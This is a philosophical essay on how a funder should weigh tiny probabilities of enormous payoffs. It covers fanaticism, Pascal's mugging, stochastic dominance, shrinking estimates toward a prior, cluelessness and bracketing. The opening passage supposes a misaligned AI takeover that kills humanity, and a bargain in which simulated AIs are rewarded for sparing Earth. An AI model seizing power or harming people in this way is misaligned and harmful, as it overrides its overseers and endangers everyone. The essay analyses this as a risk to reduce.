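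The possibility of a bargain matters more to a director concerned with people alive today. Suppose a takeover would otherwise kill all eight billion of them, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that a bargain would save them. Preventing a takeover then saves 5.6 billion people in expectation instead of eight billion, so alignment loses 30% of its value on this measure but remains very valuable. A 30% chance would be optimistic for someone who takes Matolcsi's list of possible failures seriously. He describes the proposal as far from a sure defence and says we should keep trying to prevent a takeover by ordinary means.

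The bargain also requires less of each successful world if alignment is more likely to succeed. If the share of successful worlds rises from 1% to 2%, twice as many can contribute, and each must give up 49 planets instead of 99.

A bargain could achieve more if the AI wanted only to survive or to finish a limited task. Matolcsi would guarantee the survival of a simulated AI that handed power to a successor aligned with humanity. One that merely spared Earth would have a 50% chance of survival, and one that harmed people unnecessarily would have at most 25%. A real AI with such limited goals might give up the whole universe to improve its odds of survival. Alignment researchers could therefore study how to give AI systems limited goals as a second line of defence. Such goals would also make a misaligned system easier to bargain with by ordinary means. The director can fund this research from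 her existing 40 units for alignment.

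## Checking whether a tiny probability carries the conclusion

The evidentialist's wager, like many arguments about the far future, multiplies a small probability by an enormous payoff, and the product outweighs a modest, nearly certain benefit. Before the foundation's director acts on such an argument, she should find out which of its probabilities is small.

### Three probabilities

She can estimate three probabilities separately:

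- that the cosmic premise is true;
- that her action makes a difference if it is;
- that the difference is for the better.

The premise is often the least doubtful part of these arguments. Chalmers puts the chance that we are simulated above 25%, and someone who counts all her copies may think it likely that aliens would settle our region of space.

Suppose the director is considering a $10 million grant for research on making AI systems willing to compromise with distant civilizations. She gives a 10% chance to the premise that such compromise does any good. If the premise is true, she thinks the grant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of changing how an advanced AI behaves, and that a change would have a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing equal harm. The grant has 6 chances in 10 million of helping and 4 in 10 million of harming, a net advantage of 1 in 5 million. Her doubt about the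 strange premise divides the grant's value by 10, her doubt about the direction of the change divides it by 5, and the low chance of making any difference divides it by 100,000.

Conventional AI safety work also relies on a small probability of making a difference. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $10 million on it lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in ten million. A rule against acting on such small probabilities would therefore count against most of the director's alignment budget as well as the exotic arguments.

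Pooling money affects the three probabilities differently. If a hundred funders each make a similar grant, their joint chance of making a difference may be about a hundred times as high as one funder's, so a small individual chance may just reflect a small share in a large effort. Their agreement doesn't make the premise any more likely to be true, because that depends on what the universe is like. If the work does harm, the hundred funders together will do more of it.

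### Fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

*Fanaticism* is the view that any chance of a finite good, however small, is better than a guaranteed smaller good, provided the larger good is large enough. *Tiny probabilities of great value* gives the example of a fanatic who prefers a tiny chance of Mega Utopia to a guaranteed Utopia, if Mega Utopia is good enough. Anyone who maximizes expected value is a fanatic if value has no upper limit. A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10¹⁵ lives has an expected value of a thousand lives, so by that standard it is better than saving 999 for certain.

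*Expected value theory is fanatical, but that’s a good thing* describes a choice between saving one life for certain and donating to speculative research on computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter. Expected value theory favours the donation because it has a tiny chance of making the research succeed and bringing arbitrarily many happy lives into existence.

In *Pascal's mugging*, a problem that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named in 2007, a stranger threatens to use powers from outside our simulation to kill an enormous number of people unless you give him five dollars. You think he is almost certainly lying, but whatever probability you give his story, he can name a number of victims large enough that paying has the higher expected value.

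One can refuse Pascal's mugger without rejecting every argument that rests on a small probability. The mugger wants your money, and a liar can name a large number as easily as a small one, so the probability that he is honest may fall as fast as the number rises. Paying him would also encourage other muggers. By contrast, nobody invented the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster to get funding, although advocates do choose which estimates to quote. Among the exotic arguments, threats from imagined simulators most resemble the mugger's.

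### A chain of attractive trades

Fanaticism is hard to reject because the alternatives also have strange consequences. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory recommends giving up any sure good for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous one. A timid theory allows someone to pass up an arbitrarily large potential gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A non-transitive theory can rank B above A and C above B without ranking C above A.

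Suppose the director can save a thousand lives for certain. Someone offers her a 99% chance of saving a million instead, and she accepts. The next offer is about a 98% chance of saving a billion. Each further trade multiplies the number of lives by a thousand and the chance by 0.99, and each looks excellent on its own. After a thousand trades, her chance of saving anyone is about 4 in 100,000. After two thousand, it is about 2 in a billion.

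If she makes every trade and her preferences are transitive, she must prefer the last gamble to the thousand lives she could have saved for certain. If she stops when her chance is 50%, she prefers that gamble to a 49.5% chance of saving any number of people, however large. Francis's *Summary*, a plain-language account of the paper, gives everyday examples of both faults. It would be timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper for fear of being hit by a car, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark because your lottery ticket might win tomorrow.

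Critics of fanaticism, such as Bottomley and Williamson in *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (2024), can reply that one of the trades is a mistake, however attractive it looks. But *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) reconstructs a further argument, from Beckstead and Thomas, for making every trade. The argument involves people in a distant galaxy whom nobody here can affect. The table applies it to the first trade and shows how many happy lives there would be in each case.

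| | 99% of cases | 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Project A | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Project B | 0 | 1,000 |
| Distant galaxy | 1,000 | 0 |
| Project A and the galaxy | 1,001,000 | 0 |
| Project B and the galaxy | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Project A is clearly better than project B. If the distant people are irrelevant to the choice, A is still better when we include them. With them included, A offers a 99% chance of 1,001,000 happy lives, while B offers 1,000 for certain, so preferring A means accepting the first trade in the chain. Similar tables support all the other trades.

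Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020) identifies further problems with rejecting fanaticism. Anyone who rejects it must turn down some attractive trades. They must also either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Their choices may also depend on remote events, including what happened in ancient Egypt.

Wilkinson's favourite argument concerns the ancient Indus Valley, about which historians know even less. Suppose the director would prefer a safe option to a long shot if she knew how well life went there, whatever the answer. If she is uncertain enough about it, the long shot can give her a better chance of reaching any given total of value in the world, so on almost any theory she should choose it. She must therefore choose the long shot today, even though she knows that if she spent years studying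 the Indus Valley, she would prefer the safe option whatever she found.

### Russell's replies

Russell thinks the general principles behind both arguments conflict with fanaticism. He relies on *stochastic dominance*, the principle that one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach some.

In lottery W, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. Heads on the first toss creates two happy lives, on the second four, on the third eight, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same odds, but each of their prizes is one life smaller (1, 3, 7 and so on), so W is better than either of them.

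An extra coin toss now determines how X and Y depend on W. If it lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W. If it lands tails, X and Y swap roles. Each still has a 1/2 chance of creating one life, a 1/4 chance of three and a 1/8 chance of seven, but together they always create twice as many lives as W. If distant events never matter, a copy of W here and another in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there, because W is better than X and better than Y. Yet both pairs create the same total number of lives however the coins fall.

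Given stochastic dominance, then, we cannot hold both that distant events never matter and that only the number of happy lives matters. This weakens the argument about the distant galaxy. The argument about the Indus Valley has a similar problem. It relies on the principle that one option is no better than another now if it would be no better no matter what you learned. But a fanatic must value some lotteries above every prize they offer. Suppose she must choose between two such lotteries, and the first has slightly better prizes. She prefers the first, but whichever prize she won, she would rather have the second lottery, still undrawn, than that prize. So she too chooses against what she knows she would prefer after learning more.

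Both arguments can be repaired by applying their principles only to gambles with a finite number of possible outcomes. The second also needs extra assumptions, and then supports only fanaticism about gains or fanaticism about losses. Russell sees no good reason why the principles should hold for finite gambles but fail for infinite ones, and says he does not know whether fanaticism is true. His replies do not affect the chain of trades, because anyone who stops partway along it is still timid.

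Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks but rules out the most thorough forms of both fanaticism and its opposite. One of his arguments against full fanaticism uses two lotteries that depend on the same coin tosses. The first always pays slightly more than the second, but a player who chooses it may swap her prize, once she has seen it, for a ticket in a third lottery that is worse than either. A fanatic knows that she would swap any prize for the ticket. To avoid this, she chooses the second lottery, and so always ends up with less than if she had chosen the first and kept her prize.

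### Ignoring small probabilities

The philosopher Bradley Monton and others have defended a simpler response, which is to ignore probabilities that are small enough. This rule is hard to apply because the result depends on how outcomes are divided. Suppose the director ignores any outcome with a probability below one in a million. A 1% chance of an AI catastrophe is far above that threshold. But if she divides the catastrophe into 100,000 equally likely versions, according to which company causes it, in which month and how, each has a probability of one in ten million. Under the rule, she would then ignore them all, although the total danger is the same.

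Splitting the response to a risk among several funders has a similar effect. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a billion dollars of AI safety work lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in 100,000, which is large enough to count. If a hundred foundations give $10 million each, each grant lowers it by one in ten million, which is below the threshold. Each foundation would have to treat its own grant as worthless, even if it thought the joint programme was excellent.

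A more careful version orders all the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a fixed share of the probability at each end, say 0.01%. Dividing an outcome into more detailed versions does not change its place in the order, so it does not affect what the rule ignores. This rule would exclude a one-in-a-billion chance of a vast reward, but it leaves much of the case for AI safety unaffected. If a programme lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9.9999%, the reduction is tiny, but the rule ignores neither catastrophe nor survival because neither has a tiny probability.

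*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney, 2023) shows that very modest principles, including that preferences should not be circular, conflict with the stronger view that a sure benefit is always better than a small enough change in probability, however much is at stake. Suppose the director always prefers saving one life for certain to avoiding a one-in-a-thousand chance of a loss of any size. A lottery will draw one of a thousand tickets. Someone offers to save one life whichever ticket wins, in return for a thousand deaths if ticket 1 wins. She accepts, then accepts the same offer for each of the other tickets. Whichever ticket wins, she has saved a thousand lives and lost a thousand, so she is back where she started, though she considered every trade an improvement. If each trade had risked two thousand lives instead, she would be certain to end up a thousand lives worse off.

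In practice, many separate decision-makers could make these trades. A thousand officials who each ignore a one-in-a-thousand risk can together make a disaster nearly certain, so the director has good reason to apply any threshold to the whole risk and the whole programme of work rather than to her own share of either. *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* describes the philosopher Petra Kosonen's argument that ignoring small probabilities need not defeat longtermism.

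### Limits on value and aversion to risk

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to deny that value can grow without limit. Suppose a world with *x* happy lives has a value of *x*/(*x* + 10¹²). Its value rises with every life but never reaches 1. In an otherwise empty universe, creating a million happy lives for certain is worth about one millionth. A one-in-a-billion chance of creating 10²⁴ lives is worth about one billionth, so the sure option is worth about a thousand times as much. A larger prize would barely raise the gamble's value, because 10²⁴ lives already have almost the maximum value.

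Now suppose aliens are living 10²⁴ happy lives somewhere far away. The world is already close to its maximum value, so the million extra lives from the sure option add only about 10⁻³⁰. The gamble's 10²⁴ extra lives would add 5 × 10⁻¹³, and a one-in-a-billion chance of them is worth 5 × 10⁻²². The gamble is now about 500 million times better than the sure option, although neither choice affects the aliens.

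This makes a limit on total value a poor defence against exotic cosmic arguments. The director's decision would depend on how many aliens there are, which is one of the uncertainties she hoped to set aside. She could set separate limits on the value of our region and of everywhere else. But once our region was close to its limit, even a vast improvement there could not make up for a large loss elsewhere.

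She also can't be certain that value has a limit. *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) claims that fanaticism dominates when we are uncertain about morality. One could support this by saying that the stakes are much higher if fanaticism is true. If she gives fanaticism a 1% chance and multiplies that by a large enough payoff, the 1% chance determines what she does. But multiplying in this way already treats uncertainty about fanaticism as a fanatic would. It also requires a common scale for the two moral views, as the evidentialist's wager does for two decision theories.

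Risk aversion is a weaker defence against fanaticism than it looks, because a large enough prize can still outweigh a tiny probability. Suppose the director squares the probability of any gain, so that one chance in a million counts as one in a trillion. A one-in-a-million chance of saving 10²⁴ lives is then still worth 10¹² lives, and a prize a million times larger would cancel the penalty.

This kind of risk aversion counts against betting on an unlikely cosmic premise, but it can strengthen the case for reducing a substantial risk of losing something we already expect to have, such as civilization's survival. If civilization has a 90% chance of surviving, squaring that probability gives survival a weight of 0.81. A small increase in the chance of survival then raises the weight by about 1.8 times the increase.

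### Uncertainty about the rest of the universe

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) argues that stochastic dominance can support many long shots even if we don't assume that we should maximize expected value. His argument depends on *background uncertainty*, our uncertainty about how much value exists in parts of the world that our choice does not affect.

Suppose the director is so uncertain about the value of everything she cannot affect that her plausible estimates span about a trillion lives. For any total value she might want the world to reach, saving one life makes the difference only if the world would otherwise fall short by less than one life, which has a probability of at most about one in a trillion. If a long shot with a vast payoff succeeds, it makes up almost any shortfall. So if its chance of success is well above one in a trillion, it can raise the chance of reaching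 any given total by more than saving one life does. In that case it is the better option by stochastic dominance, even for someone who dislikes risk or thinks that value has a limit.

The result requires extreme totals of background value to be fairly likely, and Tarsney assumes that we can add up value across all lives. Roughly, a long shot beats a sure benefit if its probability of success is higher than that benefit divided by the spread of the background uncertainty. He estimates that our uncertainty about how many people and animals have lived, and how well their lives went, is enough to make this spread at least billions of human lives. Taking aliens seriously makes it larger, so someone who believes that the universe may be full of life has less reason to ignore long shots.

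The table compares saving one life for about $3,500 with spending the same money on preventing extinction. It uses a spread of a trillion lives and Tarsney's assumption that humanity has at least a 1% chance of a vast future if it survives this century.

| Estimate of what money can do | Chance that $3,500 brings about the vast future | Above one in a trillion? |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion lowers extinction risk by one percentage point (Benjamin Todd) | 3.5 in a trillion | Yes |
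| $1 billion of AI safety work lowers the risk by 0.001 points (Greaves and MacAskill) | 0.35 in a trillion | No |
| $250 billion of biosecurity lowers the risk by 0.001 points (a cautious estimate of Tarsney's) | 0.0014 in a trillion | No |

If the spread were ten trillion lives, the threshold would fall to 0.1 in a trillion and the AI safety work would pass. Tarsney thinks a careful analysis would probably favour reducing existential risk over safer charities. Work that matters only if a premise with a 5% probability is true has a twentieth of the chance of success it would otherwise have, so it needs twenty times the background uncertainty to pass.

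Unlike a fixed threshold, this test does not depend on how the money is divided. If returns are constant, $35 buys a hundredth of the sure benefit and a hundredth of the chance, so the comparison stays the same. The test also allows people to refuse extreme demands. Tarsney imagines someone with a slight chance of carrying a new disease that could end humanity. If the future is valuable enough, expected value maximization could require her never to go to a restaurant again. Stochastic dominance probably would not, because her sacrifice is large compared with the tiny reduction in risk.

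### Penalizing claims of great influence

Robin Hanson suggested answering Pascal's mugging by lowering the probability instead of the value. Suppose the mugger says that the fate of a googol people (10¹⁰⁰) depends on you. In a world with that many people, very few can hold such power over all the rest, so your chance of being one of them, before any other evidence, should be around one in a googol. This *leverage penalty* cancels the size of the stakes, so the mugger's offer is worth about as much as the fate of one person, discounted further for the chance that he is lying.

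Yudkowsky objected that no evidence could then convince you. If the mugger tore open the sky and showed you the machinery behind it, there would still be perhaps a one in a billion chance that you were hallucinating. What you saw could therefore raise the odds of his story by a factor of about a billion at most, from one in 10¹⁰⁰ to one in 10⁹¹, and you would remain almost certain that he was lying. You might pay him anyway, since the expected number of victims would now be about a billion.

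The leverage penalty also weakens the ordinary case for longtermism. If there will be 10²⁴ people and only the ten billion alive now can determine whether the rest exist, the chance of being among the ten billion is one in 10¹⁴. Multiplying Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate for AI safety by that chance reduces it from a trillion lives per $100 to 0.01, which is less than half the figure for bednets. The calculation resembles the Doomsday argument, and SIA cancels this penalty too. The director should therefore not apply a leverage penalty while using SIA to argue that the universe is crowded, unless she can explain why the penalty applies in one calculation but not the other.

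The penalty mostly doesn't apply to cooperation with distant agents. In ECL, every correlated agent has the same supposed influence over all the others, so none of them has to believe it holds a rare position. Someone who wants to reject ECL needs to dispute the correlations.

### Infinite stakes

Expected value stops giving useful answers if the stakes are infinite. Suppose the positronium research could create infinitely many happy lives instead of an arbitrarily large finite number. A one-in-a-billion chance of infinite value then has the same infinite expected value as a 50% chance, even though the 50% chance seems better. Buying bednets also has a tiny chance of leading to the same discovery, perhaps because a child they save becomes a physicist, so the two donations tie. If infinite harm is also possible, the sum includes infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

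If actions are ranked by their probability of achieving an infinite good, with finite benefits used only to break ties, the slightest difference in that probability outweighs any number of lives saved today. A director whose calculation gives an infinite value has reason to question the method before moving any money.

### Removing the least likely branch

The director can test a recommendation without settling any of these disputes. She lists the scenarios in the calculation, each with a probability and a payoff. She combines scenarios that support the recommendation for the same reason, so that she cannot hide a likely scenario by dividing it into unlikely ones. Then she removes the least likely scenario and calculates again. If the recommendation changes, it depends on that scenario, and she can ask whether she would knowingly bet on something so improbable.

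The philosopher David Thorstad has questioned longtermist estimates. If humanity faces a 1% risk of extinction in every future century, it can expect to last only about a hundred centuries, which comes to 10¹² lives at ten billion a century. Longtermists often reply that the risk may fall sharply once we get through a dangerous period. Suppose the director thinks there is a 0.1% chance of this, in which case the future would contain 10²⁴ lives. The table shows how many lives $100 saves on Greaves and MacAskill's figures, with and without that possibility.

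| $100 spent on | Both branches | Without the 0.1% branch |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 billion | 1 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200,000 | 0.0002 |
| Bednets | 0.025 | 0.025 |

With both branches included, AI safety and pandemic preparation look far better than bednets. Without the unlikely branch, AI safety is still 40 times better than bednets, but bednets are 125 times better than pandemic preparation. The long-term case for pandemic preparation therefore depends on a 0.1% chance, although the director may also want to protect people alive today. The case for AI safety depends much more on the estimate of what the money can achieve than on that chance.

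The 0.1% itself needs support. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* objects to writers who give enormous values a "nontrivial" probability without offering much new argument for them. One of its examples is Bentham's Bulldog, who gives a 0.01% chance to a future of 10⁵² people. The expected number of future people is then 10⁴⁸, so reducing extinction risk by one part in 10²⁰ would save an expected 10²⁸ lives. Tarsney points out that even a one-in-a-billion-billion chance of 10⁵² lives would add 10³⁴ to the expected total. But if the probability could fall by a factor of 10¹⁴ without affecting the conclusion, the conclusion barely depends on it. By removing the branch, the director can see what the rest of her evidence supports.

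The exotic arguments differ in how much they depend on a tiny probability. Without Tomasik's guess about extraordinarily intense minds, far-future work is still a thousand times better than short-term work, so his recommendation holds. The alien argument would move money to alignment even if the director considered only scenarios with a probability of several per cent. The evidentialist's wager fails without evidential decision theory, and whether that should worry her depends on her credence in the theory. She is taking an ordinary risk if her credence is 20%, but if it is one in 100,000 and she shares her resources anyway, she is accepting the kind of long shot that fanatics and their critics disagree about.

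The test applies to branches about what the world is like. She should not use it to remove the small chance that her own grant makes a difference, because that would rule out almost every contribution to a large shared effort. Instead, she can ask whether the whole programme would have a reasonable chance of success if it were fully funded. If it would probably fail even with full funding and a true premise, it is a long shot however many funders share the cost.

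## Checking whether the estimate can be trusted

Removing the least likely branch shows how much a recommendation depends on it, but not whether the remaining numbers are right. In Tomasik's calculation, far-future work came out ten million times as valuable as short-term work, but the main inputs (T, D and F) were guesses. If each input could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand, the result could easily be wrong by a factor of more than a hundred thousand.

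### Shrinking an estimate towards a prior

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) that a rough estimate should count for less than a careful one, even if it is as likely to be too low as too high. He compared a new restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars to an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would sensibly trust the older one more. He cites a beer-rating website that adds ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, its overall average, to each beer's real ones. By that formula, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

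The imaginary reviews act as a *prior*, what one would expect before seeing the estimate. Karnofsky's formula averages the prior and the estimate, weighting each by one divided by its variance (the square of its spread, or standard deviation).

Suppose the director scores projects in powers of ten. A typical project scores 0, one ten times as good scores 1, and one ten million times as good scores 7. Her prior is centred on 0 with a spread of 1, so she expects about two thirds of projects to be within a factor of ten of the typical one. A speculative model gives a project a score of 7. If the model's error has a spread of 5, its variance is 25 and the prior's is 1, so the estimate gets 1/26 of the weight. The adjusted score is 7/26, or about 0.27, which makes the project about twice as good as a typical one. If the error has a spread of only 1, the prior and the estimate get equal weight,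 so the adjusted score is 3.5, which makes the project about 3,000 times as good as a typical one.

A discount that sounds cautious can be much too small. Someone who thinks there is a 99.99% chance the model is worthless still values the project at a thousand times the typical one. Karnofsky objects that people choose such discounts without considering how rough the estimate is or how far it is from the prior.

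The problem gets worse if the director looks at many projects and picks the one with the highest estimate, because errors in its favour probably helped put it on top. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) discusses this effect, called the *optimizer's curse*, in philanthropy. Suppose ten projects are all typical, and the error in each estimate has a spread of 5. The highest of the ten scores will average about 7.7, which makes the chosen project look about 50 million times as good as it is. A top score of 7 is therefore unsurprising even when the projects are equally good. Exotic arguments probably go through a similar selection, since people are more likely to write about a consideration that seems enormous than one that seems trivial.

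Shrinking all the estimates toward a prior before comparing them would correct for the curse if the prior were right. Coverage Critic doubts that this works in practice, and Karnofsky himself says that it usually isn't possible to state a reasonable prior for charities. The prior could be based on similar charities, all charities or all altruistic spending. He would often trust intuition over a formula.

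### What shrinkage leaves

The adjusted scores above are medians, so a project is as likely to be better than its score as worse. Someone who maximizes expected value cares about the mean, which a few extreme possibilities can raise a lot. The table gives the median and the mean for an estimate of 7.

| Spread of prior | Spread of error | Median | Mean | Mean without the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
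| 1 | 5 | 2 | 24 | 14 |
| 1 | 1 | 3,000 | 12,000 | 14 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 86,000 | 40,000 |

In the top row, half of the mean comes from a 1.2% chance that the project is more than 300 times as good as a typical one. If bednets are known to be typical, the director should still prefer the speculative project by a factor of 24. But she should already have preferred a project she knew nothing about by a factor of 14, so most of the advantage comes from her prior, and the model adds a factor of only 1.7.

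In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, Karnofsky (2014) uses medians because distributions with many extreme values produce means he considers unrealistically high. He thinks his general points apply to means too. His claim that a very rough estimate should barely change one's mind does apply to means, but his formula does not stop extreme possibilities from dominating the mean.

The shape of the prior matters as much as its spread. In a comment on GiveWell's essay, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that estimates need adjusting but thought this kind of bell curve was wrong for cases like Pascal's mugging, even on a scale of powers of ten. Suppose the director thinks one project in a thousand is ten million times as good as a typical one. After the rough estimate of 7, the chance that she has found such a project rises to about 0.26%. The median stays near 2, but the mean is about 26,000.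 To discard the estimate, she would have to be very confident that such projects don't exist, and longtermists think they do.

Karnofsky also criticizes the common practice of avoiding very low probabilities when unsure. Someone who hears that a donation might save 10⁵⁰ lives may feel too unsure to give this a probability below one in a million. She then concludes that the donation saves at least 10⁴⁴ lives in expectation, and so becomes certain that it is overwhelmingly valuable because she was unsure about the claim. She also can't treat every such claim this way, because the probabilities of more than a million incompatible claims would add up to more than 1. Karnofsky does accept small probabilities if they are well grounded, and would happily pay a dollar for a reliable 10/*N* chance of saving *N* lives, however large *N* is.

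### When the sign is unknown

A scale of powers of ten cannot represent projects that do harm. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) discuss Andreas Mogensen's example of a choice between the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bednets, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. Bednets look far better, but saving lives increases the population, which might speed up progress or exhaust resources. Those effects could matter much more than the lives saved.

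In their version, saving a child is worth 10 and granting a wish is worth 1. The outcome for future generations is worth −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't. The probability that resources run out is 30% after a donation to Make-A-Wish. After a donation for bednets, it is somewhere between 30% and 80%, and the evidence doesn't narrow it further. The expected value of donating to Make-A-Wish is therefore 6, while the expected value of donating for bednets could be anything from −60 to 15.

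The range from 30% to 80% is an *imprecise credence*, a set of probabilities that represents someone's belief when no single number is justified. Kollin and colleagues count one option as better only if it is at least as good on every probability in the set and better on at least one. Neither charity meets that standard, so the donor is clueless about which is better overall and may choose either. Hilary Greaves and Mogensen earlier used imprecise credences to model cluelessness in the same way.

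Cluelessness differs from a tie because a slight improvement to one option would break a tie. If saving the child were worth 20 instead of 10, bednets would be worth between −50 and 25, and the donor would still be clueless. A donor who insisted on a single probability would get an answer, but the answer would depend on whether that probability was above or below 36%, and she has no evidence about which is right.

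Greaves and MacAskill would exclude their lowest figure for AI safety work, 0.001 lives per $100, even from a set of probabilities like this. Kollin and colleagues call this confidence unjustified, because efforts to prevent catastrophes can backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely. Research on new pathogens could help someone build a bioweapon, and publicity about catastrophic risks could give malicious people ideas. These examples show that harm is possible, but not that it is likely enough to cancel the expected benefit. The director would have to examine the particular AI safety grant to know whether its risk of harm is that high.

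### Consequences nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, makes a more general argument. We cannot conceive of many of the futures that matter, a condition he calls *unawareness*, so an ordinary expected-value calculation leaves them out. He considers a version of expected value that includes them, and argues that people who care impartially about all consequences should suspend judgment about which strategy has the higher expected value in this sense.

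One way to include possibilities that nobody has thought of is to add a single "catch-all" possibility that stands for all of them. Suppose a project looks better than the alternative by 10 units on the outcomes the director has listed, and she gives the catch-all a probability of 5%. If the average difference between the two options under the catch-all could be anything from −1,000 to 1,000, the project's overall advantage could be anything from −40.5 to 59.5. She can narrow that range only by claiming to know something about possibilities she has never considered.

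She can't assume that unknown considerations cancel out exactly, or nearly so, just because she doesn't know which side they favour. The alien argument was once an unknown consideration, and on Riché's figures it removes about three quarters of the long-term value of preventing extinction. One such discovery doesn't show that unknown considerations lean one way overall, so they may still cancel out.

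*Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports on a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument, which drew 76 essays in August 2026. The judges were Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni himself, and the essays did not significantly change their minds. Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objected that a single dissenting probability can turn a clear preference into no preference. He argued that preferences should come in degrees, and suggested measuring them by dividing the distance between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths.

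His formula gives the two charities a score of 0.76 in favour of Make-A-Wish. If the probability that resources run out after a bednet donation were between 30% and 40%, the score would be 0.2 in favour of bednets. Clifton's main concern was that the boundaries of such sets are hopelessly fuzzy in practice. This example supports him, since nobody could say whether the upper limit should be 80% or 40%.

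### Setting aside what one cannot judge

Kollin and colleagues propose *bracketing*, setting aside the effects one is clueless about and deciding based on the rest. In its bottom-up form, the donor asks which option is better for each beneficiary and ignores those for whom she can't tell. She therefore ignores future generations, compares 10 with 1 and chooses bednets.

This can go wrong when beneficiaries matter together. In the table, a coin flip determines who benefits from each of two options, and the donor has no idea how likely heads is.

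| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A, heads | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Option A, tails | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Option B, heads | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Option B, tails | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

She can't say which option is better for person 2 or person 3, so under bottom-up bracketing she ignores them and chooses A for the sake of person 1. But B does more good however the coin lands. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a top-down form, in which she looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries for which she can compare the options. Here she can compare A and B for all three people together, so she chooses B. An essay that shared second place in the competition defended the bottom-up form, arguing that our reasons to help come from individual people and not from totals.

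Beneficiaries can also be regions of space and time, so the method can be applied to aliens. Suppose the director is clueless about whether distant galaxies would be better off with our descendants or with aliens, so she sets those galaxies aside. The alien argument then gives her no reason to move money from preventing extinction to alignment. But the vast population that might live there no longer gives her a reason to prevent extinction either. If she is also clueless about Earth's distant future, only near-term effects remain. Bracketing would then probably favour people alive today, and Kollin and colleagues conclude that it favours near-term work in general.

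The result for simulations depends on what she brackets. Kollin and colleagues mention that one could set aside possible states of the world instead of beneficiaries. Suppose she has no idea how simulators would react to anything people do, so she can't say which project would be better if we are simulated. If she set aside the possibility that we are simulated, she would act as if we were not, and the simulation argument would not reduce the value of far-future work. If she instead divided the world into regions, she would set aside the simulators' world and perhaps the far future, but not the people around her. She would then follow Hanson's advice to live more for today. Because the same doubts can lead to opposite advice, she would need a further reason to prefer one division to the other.

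Bracketing can also produce circular preferences. Suppose that option A gives 3 units to people nearby and none to a distant region, and option C gives them 1 and 10. Option B gives people nearby 2 units and the distant region anything from −100 to 100. The director prefers A to B and B to C, because she sets the distant region aside in both comparisons. But she prefers C to A, because C's total is 11 units and A's is 3. Someone could charge her a small fee for each swap until she is back to the option she started with. Kollin and colleagues prevent this by applying bracketing to whole plans, after excluding those that ordinary consequentialism would reject at some step. They suspect that their solution fails in some cases where one could gather more information. A commenter on *Bracketing cluelessness*, a less formal presentation of the theory, adds that bracketing may also set aside the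 value of information.

DiGiovanni, one of the paper's co-authors, doubts that the best-motivated versions of bracketing will guide action. For example, a donation for bednets seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and the overall balance is unclear. The donor can't leave those people out of her decision, because she knows which option is better for each of them.

### One model or several

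In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Karnofsky compares two ways to make a decision. A sequence thinker builds one model, puts in her best guess for each step and accepts the result. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several perspectives and limits the weight of each according to its *robustness*, roughly the odds that its conclusion would stay the same after more information and thought.

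His example is a choice between vaccinating children and doing basic research that might help humanity settle space. A sequence thinker discounts the research by 95% because the numbers are speculative, 75% for doubts about the organization, 80% for expert opinion and 95% because such charities have a poorer track record. Together these discounts divide its value by 8,000, which makes little difference if its goal is 200 billion times as important. A cluster thinker counts the calculation as one uncertain point in favour of the research, and the better organization, expert opinion and track record as firmer points for vaccination. She gives a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as important as another no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times as important.

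Karnofsky gives several reasons to prefer cluster thinking for final decisions. A long chain of reasoning fails if one step is badly wrong. Robin Hanson listed ten conditions for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) to be worthwhile, and gave each a probability of 50–80%. The probability that all ten hold is then between 0.1% and 11%. If one of them should have been given one in 100,000 instead, the combined probability would be little more than one in a million at best. Forgotten conditions usually make a plan look too good, so such errors don't average out. Karnofsky also imagines a drunk person whose reasoning favours jumping from a height. Any discount she applied for being drunk would come from the same impaired judgement, so she is safer with a fixed limit on how much an uncertain argument can influence her decision.

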